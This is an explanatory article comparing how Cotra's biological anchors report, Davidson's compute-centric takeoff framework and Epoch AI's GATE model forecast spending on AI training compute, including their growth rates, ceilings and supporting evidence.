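# How Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's compute-centric framework and Epoch's GATE model set AI spending

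## What an AI spending rule is and what it has to decide

Developers train AI models such as chatbots by using specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers repeatedly, which improves its output. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A large training run takes an enormous number of them, which requires spending on chips, buildings and electricity. Models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable, so forecasting AI progress also requires forecasting how much money will be spent on computation. A spending rule is the part of a forecasting model that supplies this second forecast. Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's compute-centric framework and Epoch's GATE are three widely used forecasting models with very different spending rules.

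Ajeya Cotra wrote the oldest of the three, known as biological anchors, at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, estimates the year in which an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra split the problem into two estimates. The first is how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points (the "anchors"). The second is when a project could pay for that much computation, which she estimated using a spending rule. Her median date was about 2050. She released the report as a draft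 and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, builds on Cotra's work but estimates a different quantity, the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can readily automate all of them. Davidson treats this as a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra training that the more capable AI needs, and his best guess is 10,000 times as much. The speed is how fast the largest training run grows, which he calculates with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. His median estimate is about three years. Growth in the largest run depends partly on spending, so a rule that allows more spending shortens the estimate.

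*GATE* (2025) describes the newest of the three models, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It simulates how AI automation and the world economy affect each other. AI takes over tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imagined single decision-maker, the social planner, divides all output to maximise the welfare of a representative household over time. GATE calculates AI spending by solving the planner's problem, whereas Cotra and Davidson use assumptions about spending as inputs.

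### The identity behind the models

All three models rely on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 needed only a tenth of the operations that those of 2020 needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 would count as ten. Davidson writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

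Cotra's estimate of what a project can afford has the same three factors. To see how they trade off, suppose a project has $100 million to spend and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is roughly what a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip yields in a year of uninterrupted use, based on the figures in *GATE*.

| | Algorithmic efficiency | FLOP per dollar | Dollars | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
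| Starting point | 1 | 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 10²⁶ |
| Ten times the budget | 1 | 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 10²⁷ |
| Chips ten times better | 1 | 10¹⁹ | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| Algorithms ten times better | 10 | 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 10²⁷ |

The last three rows give the same result, so a spending rule matters as much to these forecasts as a theory of chip progress. A company can multiply its budget within a year if it has the money, while better chips take years of research. But budgets can't keep multiplying indefinitely. Four more tenfold increases from $1 billion would bring spending to $10 trillion, about a tenth of what the world produces in a year.

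Money also improves the other two factors by paying for research. In both Davidson's and Epoch AI's models, a dollar can buy computation now or fund research that makes later dollars go further. In GATE, better algorithms improve the use of every chip already installed, while better chips help only with new purchases, so a tenfold gain in chip design raises the total stock of computation gradually.

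The product leaves out the length of training runs, which Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra and Davidson ignored. A developer who keeps the same chips on one run for six months instead of three gets twice the computation without buying more chips. Epoch AI also concedes that a single number for algorithmic efficiency doesn't distinguish between reducing the computation needed for known tasks and making new tasks possible.

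### Doubling times and growth rates

Forecasters state growth in several units, which are easy to mix up. A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. An instantaneous growth rate, g, compounds at every moment, so after t years the quantity has multiplied by e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is then 0.693 divided by g.

A budget that doubles every two years has an instantaneous growth rate of 0.693 / 2, or about 35% a year. Over a full year it multiplies by e^0.347, or 1.41, so comparing one year's total with the previous year's gives growth of 41%. The budget grows 32-fold in ten years, but someone who mistook the 41% for an instantaneous rate would expect about 60-fold growth.

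Davidson's growth rates are all instantaneous, so his 17% means doubling about every four years. His summary is inconsistent in one place, where it equates tripling every year with a growth rate of 72%. At an instantaneous rate of 72%, a quantity only slightly more than doubles in a year. Tripling requires 110%.

Instantaneous rates turn the product into a sum. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, plus that of FLOP per dollar, plus that of dollars spent. Alexander prefers yearly multiples, which have to be multiplied. He cites estimates that John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, took from Epoch AI. In these, physical computation in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows almost elevenfold. As instantaneous rates these are 128% and 110%, for a total of 238%. Growth can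 also be counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year up to mid-2022, which is about a tripling.

### Three sums that all pass for "AI spending"

The spending rule in each model governs a different sum of money.

Cotra's "willingness to spend" is the most that any actor would pay for the computation of a single training run. It excludes salaries, failed experiments and the chips that serve customers once the model is finished. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives this as a reason her dates might be too early, because a project also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to set up the training.

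Davidson gets to the cost of the run in two steps:

dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on computation × share of the world's computation that the run uses

Suppose the world spends $100 billion on computation and the largest training run uses 1% of it, or $1 billion. If a developer raises that share to 10%, the run's budget grows tenfold without anyone buying another chip. A developer can do this quickly but not often, because the share cannot exceed 100%. World spending grows more slowly. Davidson estimated its growth from the recent growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

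GATE defines AI spending most broadly. It includes chips, chip factories and data centres, as well as hardware and software research. The planner buys all this for the whole economy, then divides the resulting computation between training new models and running existing ones. The largest training run grows by the computation the planner assigns to it and has no separate dollar budget.

These sums can differ greatly for a single data centre. Amelia Michael and Epoch AI's Ben Cottier estimate that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner writes off the purchase evenly over four years, the site costs $10.4 billion a year, including operation. A training run that occupies the whole site for three months then costs a quarter of that, or $2.6 billion, which is the number to compare with Cotra's forecast. The number to compare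 with GATE's is the $38 billion, which is nearly fifteen times as much and is due before the run begins.

### What the rule has to fix

Whichever sum it covers, a spending rule has to specify the level at which spending starts, how fast it grows, what changes that pace, where it stops growing, and whether economic growth caused by AI enlarges the budget.

An error in the starting level carries through the whole forecast. If spending doubles every two years and the first figure is four times too high, the forecast reaches every later spending level four years too soon. Cotra starts her forecast in 2025 because she expected spending to scale up rapidly before then and grow more slowly afterwards. GATE's starting figure can't be set directly, because the model's planner chooses how much to spend. Epoch AI instead adjusts the share of tasks that AI has already automated until the planner spends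 the same share of world output on computation as the world actually does.

Cotra sets the growth rate of spending by picking a doubling time. Davidson picks several growth rates, partly by looking at how fast other industries grew when demand rose suddenly. He calls these "hacky assumptions" and says they don't model anyone's incentives. GATE has no growth rate parameter. Its spending growth depends on what the planner expects AI to yield and on how much the household values consumption today over consumption later.

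The rules also differ in what changes the pace of spending. In Cotra's rule, spending before the ceiling depends only on the date, regardless of what AI can do. In Davidson's, investment speeds up at a moment he calls "wake-up", when the relevant actors recognise AI's economic potential. He ties this moment to the share of tasks that AI can automate. The standard version of GATE has no such moment, because its planner knows from the start how much automation each amount of computation will bring. In an optional version, the planner is unsure of this and learns over time, which tends to make investment more cautious.

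AI spending must have some ceiling, because a sum that keeps doubling soon exceeds the whole economy. Cotra caps the cost of a training run at a fixed share of frontier GDP, the yearly output of the largest national economy. Davidson's cap is a share of gross world product (GWP). GATE requires only that consumption, AI investment and all other investment together not exceed what the economy produces. The model's planner stays well below that limit mostly because the faster it expands the stock of chips, the more each additional chip costs.

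A cap set as a share of output rises and falls with output, which is why the last of the five matters so much. After twenty years, an economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.8 times as large, while one that grows by 10% a year is 6.7 times as large. A cap of 1% of GDP grows by the same factor. Cotra's rule doesn't include this acceleration, so spending grows at about 3% a year once it reaches the cap. Karnofsky saw that this could make her forecast too slow, since AI that falls short of transformative might still earn enough to pay for larger runs. In Davidson's framework, if AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster. GATE has the same feedback, because higher output leaves its planner more to invest.

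### Where the money can come from

A rule can settle all five matters without specifying who pays. An AI developer can spend the revenue from its AI products. A company with other business lines, such as advertising or cloud computing, can also spend the profits from those. Economists call both internal financing. External financing comes from outside the firm. The firm can sell new shares, which give investors part of the ownership and leave them to bear the loss if AI earns less than expected. It can also borrow, but then it owes interest and repayment on fixed dates, whether or not the AI has earned anything by then.

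The state is the remaining source. It can tax or borrow on a scale that no company can match, and it may have reasons to spend other than profit. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* examines a project that the US government starts and that pools private computing resources. Investment in computation reaches a share of US GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. The paper assumes the political support and the money, and looks mainly at physical limits such as electric power.

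These differences matter because the owner of the $38 billion data centre has to raise most of that sum before the site has any customers, so the site's own revenue cannot pay for it. In a footnote, Davidson mentions two possible sources of money, reinvested revenue from AI products and outside investors won over by impressive demonstrations, and says he models neither in detail. The issue does not arise in GATE, because the planner already controls all output and the model contains no firms, lenders or interest rates.

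## Biological anchors: spending doubles until it reaches 1% of GDP

Cotra's rule assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, that this cost at first doubles every two years but never exceeds 1% of frontier GDP, and that frontier GDP grows by 3% a year. All amounts are in 2020 dollars, so the growth excludes inflation. The template spreadsheet that Cotra released with her report contains all four values. Epoch AI's guide, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, has the same two-year doubling and 1% ceiling.

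However, Cotra's best-guess forecast seems to use a slower pace than the two-year doubling time in her written argument. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with the results of a forecasting tournament, gives Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years. Cotra reviewed the comparison and agreed that this figure could stand for the whole period from 2025 onwards.

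Spending growth also slows as spending approaches the ceiling. Cotra's template labels its doubling time "at start of period", and Hadshar describes a doubling time that lengthens until spending reaches the cap and grows in step with GDP. Assuming a fixed doubling time up to a hard limit is a simplification, but it is easier to calculate and gives a fair idea of the timing.

### When spending meets the ceiling

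US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and five years of 3% growth would bring it to roughly $24 trillion in 2025. The ceiling then starts at $240 billion, or 240 times the cost of the largest run. With a hard limit, the largest run t years after 2025 costs the smaller of these two amounts:

$1 billion × 2^(t/2)

$240 billion × 1.03^t

Spending equals the ceiling when 2^(t/2) = 240 × 1.03^t. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 0.347t = 5.48 + 0.030t, so t = 5.48 / 0.317, or 17.3 years. Spending therefore reaches the ceiling in 2042, when the largest run costs about $400 billion. After that, spending grows by 3% a year and takes 23 years to double.

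A logistic curve is one simple way to model the gradual version. Spending grows faster than GDP, but the gap between the two growth rates narrows as spending nears the ceiling. When spending reaches half the ceiling, the gap is half what it was at the start. The table compares this curve with the hard limit and with a hard limit that uses Cotra's slower doubling time. Amounts are in billions of 2020 dollars.

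| Year | 1% ceiling | Hard limit, doubling every 2 years | Gradual slowdown, starting at 2 years | Hard limit, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 240 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 278 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 2035 | 322 | 32 | 29 | 16 |
| 2040 | 374 | 181 | 122 | 64 |
| 2045 | 433 | 433 | 305 | 256 |
| 2050 | 502 | 502 | 463 | 502 |

Whether spending levels off gradually or stops abruptly at the ceiling makes little difference before 2035. On the gradual path, spending reaches half the ceiling, about $200 billion, in 2042 and nine-tenths of it around 2049. The choice between a doubling time of 2 years and one of 2.5 years has a larger effect in the 2030s, because the slower pace halves the budget by 2035 and delays reaching a hard ceiling by five years, to 2047. By 2050 all three paths are within 10% of each other, because by then the ceiling determines how much is spent.

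### Cotra's reasons for the $1 billion and the doubling time

The starting figure of $1 billion for a training run in 2025 was itself a bold forecast in 2020. The largest runs that year cost about $1 million, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an online commentary on Cotra's report, so the forecast implied a thousandfold increase. The same commentary splits the long-run growth of effective compute in Cotra's forecast into a factor of about 10^3.5 from better algorithms, another 10^3.5 from cheaper computation and 10^6 from larger budgets. Three of the six orders of magnitude from larger budgets therefore come before the spending rule starts in 2025.

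A thousandfold increase in five years means spending doubles ten times, or once every six months. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra thought this consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She guessed that the largest unreleased model had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and expected a run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She also argued that several companies were excited enough about deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research results or modest commercial value. That amount is less than $1 billion and is closer to the $300 million starting point of her conservative forecast. If spending started there and doubled every two years, it would reach the ceiling in about 2046.

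For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company could spend on a training run in 2040. She assumed that the company had already paid for a $1 billion run and had a chance of building a transformative model, which would give it an enormous incentive to spend more.

Cotra first considered how much cash large technology companies held. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion, while Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few people at the top of such a company could commit tens of billions to a sufficiently lucrative project. The market value of these companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought that one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single risky venture, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected AI companies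 to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that a company could spend "hundreds of billions" on a transformative project by about 2040.

Only part of that money would pay for the final training run. Cotra estimates that salaries, data and smaller experiments bring the cost of a whole project to between 2 and 10 times the cost of the run's computation. A $500 billion project could therefore include a run costing anything from $50 billion to $250 billion. She settled on $100 billion for the run.

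Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounds to "about two". As the table shows, a strict two-year doubling overshoots her $100 billion in 2040 by 81%, and a 2.5-year doubling falls 36% short. The gradual path comes closest, at $122 billion, so the slowdown improves the fit even before spending would reach the ceiling.

### The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons

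Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run could reach about 1% of GDP, a ceiling she based on two government projects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years.

Spread evenly, those totals come to 0.34% of GDP a year for Manhattan and 0.9% for Apollo. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, puts both programmes at about 0.4% a year, which is close to Cotra's figure for Manhattan but less than half her figure for Apollo. At 0.4% a year for four years, Apollo would have cost about as much as Manhattan as a share of GDP.

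The 1% ceiling is lower than Cotra's totals for Manhattan and Apollo, but it covers only the computation for one run. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much, as Cotra estimated, a project whose run reaches the ceiling would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is between her totals for Manhattan and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo. In 2042, when the run costs $400 billion, the project would cost between $0.8 trillion and $4 trillion. Cotra's argument from corporate cash and borrowing supports only hundreds of billions, and the rule doesn't specify who would supply the rest.

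Frontier GDP is also a debatable base for the ceiling. It suits a national project, but large technology companies sell and raise money worldwide. World output is roughly four times that of the United States, so a ceiling of 1% of gross world product (GWP) would be two doublings higher, and spending would reach it a little over four years later. Davidson, who uses GWP, also sets a higher percentage.

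The growth rate of 3% is the least contentious input. Cotra chose it because the US economy had grown at about that rate over the previous few decades, and she expected spending on computation to eventually grow as fast as the largest economy. The rate has little effect until spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP. If GDP did not grow at all, spending would reach the ceiling only a year and a half sooner, though at $240 billion instead of $400 billion.

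### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the answers to this question and to others about chip prices and algorithms into inputs for Cotra's model. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question.

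| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
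| The same by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| The same by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Cotra's rule gives around $500 billion for that year, more than 1,600 times as much. On the superforecasters' path, spending would not reach the 1% ceiling until about 2190. Their uncertainty ranges narrow this gap only slightly, since the high end for 2024 was $70 million and the shortest doubling time that Hadshar derived was 6.7 years.

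With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's model moves from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending contributes more to this shift than any other input in the comparison. The experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, yet they led to similar dates. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs, so those inputs don't amount to an endorsement of the model. The direct question also defined transformative AI differently, by a year in which world output grows by more than 15%.

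Cotra and the superforecasters disagree about spending largely because they used different methods. Cotra asked what a company could pay for an immensely valuable model and projected spending up to that sum. Many of the superforecasters took the cost of runs in 2022 and applied a modest multiplier. In written arguments that Hadshar quotes, their teams said that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would hold back language models. One team noted that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on an earlier trend, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had cost only $4.6 million. Another suggested that developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, in which case total spending could rise a great deal while each run stayed cheap. Cotra's rule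 doesn't account for this possibility, because it sets only the cost of a single run.

The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable. The tournament's starting date is a year earlier than Cotra's, and Cotra expected that the most expensive run at any time would be unreleased and would cost 2 to 8 times as much as the largest published run. The tournament's rules also counted unreleased models, but the forecasters did not discuss them. Multiplying their $35 million by 2 to 8 gives $70 million to $280 million. The top of that range is close to Cotra's conservative $300 million, but not to her main forecast.

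In 2023 Hadshar checked both forecasts against Epoch AI's estimates of what training runs had cost. The most expensive run to date had already passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, even though they had more recent evidence than Cotra. Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times the estimated cost of that run, so it was unclear which forecast would be closer. Hadshar thought both would probably be wrong, and the superforecasters much more so. Her own guess was $650 million for 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative and main figures, with a doubling time of three years. She chose a longer doubling time partly because she saw the Manhattan and Apollo comparisons as an upper bound. On her numbers, spending would reach a hard ceiling in about 2054.

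The timing of the tournament explains some of the error. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, during a market slump for technology companies and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a forecast for 2050 should not depend so heavily on one year's budgets. Cotra avoided that mistake by asking how much transformative AI would be worth.

### How Cotra revised the inputs

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but the same slump made her slightly more cautious about spending. She thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, because the downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. She did not give a new figure, and Hadshar's later comparison still uses $1 billion.

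She revised the price of computation far more. For 2025 she raised the number of FLOP that a dollar buys nearly tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Three corrections together account for the increase. Her original estimate had relied on an ageing Nvidia chip, whose successor did 2 to 3 times as much work per dollar. It had also used public rental prices, although large companies pay 2 to 3 times less. Finally, it had assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's capacity, but developers had since reached about half.

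Spending that doubles every two years would take about six and a half years to raise effective compute as much as this correction did. Cotra's forecast could therefore move earlier even as she grew more doubtful about spending.

### What cannot change the path

Cotra's spending path depends only on the date. If spending doubles every two years, the largest training run costs $32 billion in 2035, even if progress stalls in 2030 and customers cancel their subscriptions. It costs the same if AI products earn hundreds of billions of dollars by then, or if a model takes over half of all office work.

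This fits poorly with Cotra's reasons for the path. Her estimate for 2040 assumes that companies see a chance of building a transformative model, and that AI companies have grown as a share of the economy because AI kept improving. Both conditions depend on what AI can do and what it earns. She chose a doubling time that reflects an expectation of success, then held it fixed.

This approach can be defended because Cotra wanted to know when a project could afford to train a transformative model. By assumption, developers would see at that point that such a model was within reach, so the right quantity to estimate is what they would pay knowing that. The defence is weaker for earlier years, when developers have to decide on each larger run without knowing whether it will bring them close. For those years, the path is better read as what a confident developer might spend.

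Cotra's fixed growth rate for GDP makes the ceiling on spending too low if AI speeds up economic growth. If AI raised US growth from 3% to 10% a year from 2035 and spending kept doubling every two years, spending would reach the ceiling in 2044 at about $775 billion, compared with 2042 at $400 billion under Cotra's assumption. Some of the tournament's participants similarly argued that an economic boom driven by AI could raise the limit on spending almost without bound.

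The model also treats inputs such as the halving time of computation prices as single fixed values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* endorses his criticism. The same criticism applies to spending. Cotra published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, but each uses a single spending path from 2025 to 2100. The probabilities within each forecast mainly reflect her uncertainty about how much computation a transformative model needs.

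## The compute-centric framework: spending speeds up once AI can automate 6% of tasks

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) assumes that several kinds of AI spending start growing faster once AI can automate 6% of tasks, a point called wake-up. AI takes the same share of GWP the day after wake-up as the day before, and the share then rises faster than it did before. A common shorthand for this rule, that the world moves a larger share of its output into AI at 6%, can wrongly suggest that the share jumps. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares the whole forecast to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still too steep to ski down.

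### What the 6% measures

Davidson divides cognitive work into tasks and weights each one by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their workflows to use the AI within a year by making this a priority. There must also be enough computation to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the task. The 6% is therefore the share of tasks AI could automate, and the share it actually automates may be much lower.

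Automating 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year, far more than the tens of billions invested yearly in AI hardware and software when Davidson wrote. The figure is scaled down from his estimate that automating 20% of these tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He bases that estimate on world output of about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which is paid to human labour.

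The threshold stands in for decisions by the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that they will recognise AI's potential at the very latest when AI is producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, because impressive demonstrations will show what is coming. To simulate each of them, he would need to know what they believe about AI, what their rivals are doing and how much money they can raise. He uses a single trigger instead, which leaves out their incentives. Unlike Cotra's calendar-based path, the trigger makes spending respond to AI progress, so wake-up never happens if AI stops improving when it can automate 4% of tasks.

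In the simulation, the timing of wake-up depends on the effective compute used in the largest training run. With Davidson's best guesses, a run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP produces AI that can perform every cognitive task, and 10³² is enough for 20% of them. In the model's code, 5% of tasks require about 4 × 10³⁰ and 10% require about 1.4 × 10³¹, so the 6% threshold for wake-up is at roughly 5 × 10³⁰. A developer that trains a larger model therefore brings wake-up closer for everyone else.

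Open Philanthropy's published version of Davidson's summary puts wake-up at 6% of tasks in the main text but at 3% in one footnote. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy makes little difference, because on the model's curve automating 3% of tasks takes about half as much effective compute as automating 6%, and the effective compute of the largest training run would double in roughly a year.

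### World spending and the share that one run uses

The largest run's budget is world spending on computation multiplied by the share of the world's computation that the run uses. Each factor has its own growth rate and cap.

After wake-up, Davidson expects world spending to grow at about 22% a year, doubling about every three years. GWP grows at 3% without help from AI, so spending as a share of GWP grows at about 19%. He based the 22% on how fast the world could produce more chips, because he expects production to be the bottleneck once everyone wants them. His "dollars" are therefore closer to a count of chips at constant prices. If buyers bid up the price of chips, actual spending would rise faster than his rule implies, but the extra spending wouldn't buy more computation.

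World spending on chips for AI grows faster than the economy until it reaches 10% of GWP. *Takeoff speeds report* bases this limit on the share of GDP that now pays human wages, which is about 60%. If AI did the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips. Davidson cut this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI labour will be cheaper than human labour.

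The share used by a single run is also capped at 10%. A developer could reach that cap by using 30% of the world's computation for four months, which Davidson already finds somewhat aggressive. Together, the two caps limit one run to 1% of GWP (10% of 10%), which is about $1 trillion at today's output and about four times Cotra's ceiling. A few passages in the *Takeoff speeds report* still cap world spending at 30% of GWP, which would let one run cost 3% of GWP. The choice of cap rarely affects the simulation, because AI can usually perform all cognitive tasks before the largest run becomes that expensive.

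How fast the share rises towards its cap is less clear, because Davidson's figures for it are inconsistent. His summary equates tripling every year with a growth rate of 72%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he first estimates that the share will rise tenfold about every two years, a growth rate of 110%, but he uses 75% when he adds up the total.

Tripling is the better-supported reading. Davidson argues for the tenfold rise every two years, which is slightly more than tripling each year, and he repeats the tripling when he describes how the simulation works. The slower rate appears in a simplified estimate he makes without AI automation. In that estimate, effective compute in the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 afterwards, and the difference of 0.3 is equivalent to doubling each year.

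The table shows how much this matters if, at wake-up, the world spends $100 billion a year on computation and the largest run uses 1% of it. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Years after wake-up | World spending | Largest run, if its share triples each year | Largest run, if its share grows at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 125 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 155 | 14 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 194 | 19 | 17 |
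| 5 | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 903 | 90 | 90 |

The share reaches the 10% cap after 2.1 years if it triples each year, and after 3.2 years at the slower rate of 72%. The gap between the two columns is widest around the second year and disappears once both runs have reached the cap. Both budgets then grow at 22% with world spending. If the share started at 0.1%, the slower rate would delay reaching the cap by about two years instead of one.

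Davidson gives an extreme example of how quickly the share could rise. A single large buyer could agree to buy most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The buyer could then train a model with 100 times the computation of any earlier one, even if world chip production didn't grow.

### Growth before wake-up

How much spending speeds up depends on how fast it was growing before. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects the cost of the largest training run to rise from roughly $10 million in 2022, for Google's PaLM language model, to $4 billion in 2030. That is about a 400-fold rise, or 75% a year. He expects world spending on the relevant chips to rise about fivefold, or 20% a year. The largest run's share of that spending must therefore rise 80-fold, or 55% a year.

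This uses up most of the share's room to grow. Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated for Davidson that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they ran nonstop for a year. Adding weaker processors, such as those in phones, raises the total about tenfold. A tenth of these totals is 1,000 to 10,000 times what PaLM's training used. Davidson forecasts that the share will have room to grow only 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030, and the simulation's central case uses 10-fold. He holds the share constant from 2030 until wake-up.

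The table collects his central estimates, including those for research, as instantaneous yearly rates.

| | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | about 20% to 2030 | 22% | 10% of GWP |
| Largest run's share of computation | about 55% to 2030, then 0% | 110% | 10% |
| Hardware research inputs | 4% | 17% | 1% of GWP |
| Software research labour | 20% | 25% | a share of GWP |

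World spending on computation hardly accelerates after wake-up. Before 2030 it can grow quickly because AI chips take factory space from other chips, but that has to stop once factories make mostly AI chips. Growth of 22% after wake-up therefore requires new factories. Keeping up the old growth rate from a much larger base is a substantial change, though not what most people would picture as the world waking up.

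Nearly all the acceleration comes from the largest run's share. If wake-up happens before 2030, the growth rate of the run's budget rises from about 75% to about 132%. Once the share reaches 10%, the budget's growth rate falls to 22%, much lower than Davidson expects for the 2020s. Developers who spend heavily before wake-up therefore leave less room for a burst afterwards. Davidson notes that scaling up early would be one sure way to prevent a sudden hundredfold jump once AI is powerful, but he doesn't recommend it, partly because larger runs could set off wake-up and leave less time for safety work.

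### The evidence for 22% and for tripling

Davidson had no direct evidence on how fast chip production grows when the whole world wants more chips, so he looked for cases that resemble it. He describes the results in the *Takeoff speeds report* as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". These are the main cases for world spending on computation:

| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson took from it |
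|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson excluded the semiconductor industry as the least informative, because weak demand had limited its growth and demand after wake-up would be far higher. The midpoints of the other three ranges average 21.7%, which he rounded to 22%. Including the semiconductor industry would lower the average only to about 19%.

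Most of the weaknesses in the three cases Davidson kept suggest that they overstate how fast the chip industry can grow. TSMC could take customers and experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do, and its workforce grew by only 8% a year. Wartime governments expanded munitions output largely by refitting existing factories, whereas cutting-edge chips need specialised plants and a far more complicated supply chain. The figure for chip factories assumes that the world can double their number in the time it takes to build one, which Davidson calls aggressive. He would be surprised by annual growth below 10% (a doubling time of seven years) or above 40% (21 months).

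To estimate how fast the largest run's share of world spending would grow, Davidson started with the period from 2012 to 2018, when the computation used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, a growth rate of 210%. He subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and another 30 for higher world spending, which left 150% for the share, or a tenfold rise every 18 months. He then lowered this to 110% because he expected the engineering to get harder, especially spreading one training run efficiently over many more chips. He could imagine the share rising a hundredfold in a single year with enough effort, or taking four years to rise tenfold. This range is much wider than the one for world spending, and the estimate is based on a single period in which runs were small and easy to enlarge.

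### Research budgets follow the same pattern

Research spending also grows faster at wake-up. For hardware research, growth in the inputs, human labour and physical capital, rises from about 4% a year to 17%. Most of Davidson's evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* comes from the United States after the Second World War. Defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research at 17% from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew at 36% from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Davidson also looked at companies in the chip industry with fast-growing sales. From 2016 to 2021, research spending grew at 19% at Nvidia and 17% at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, but at only 4% to 5% at TSMC.

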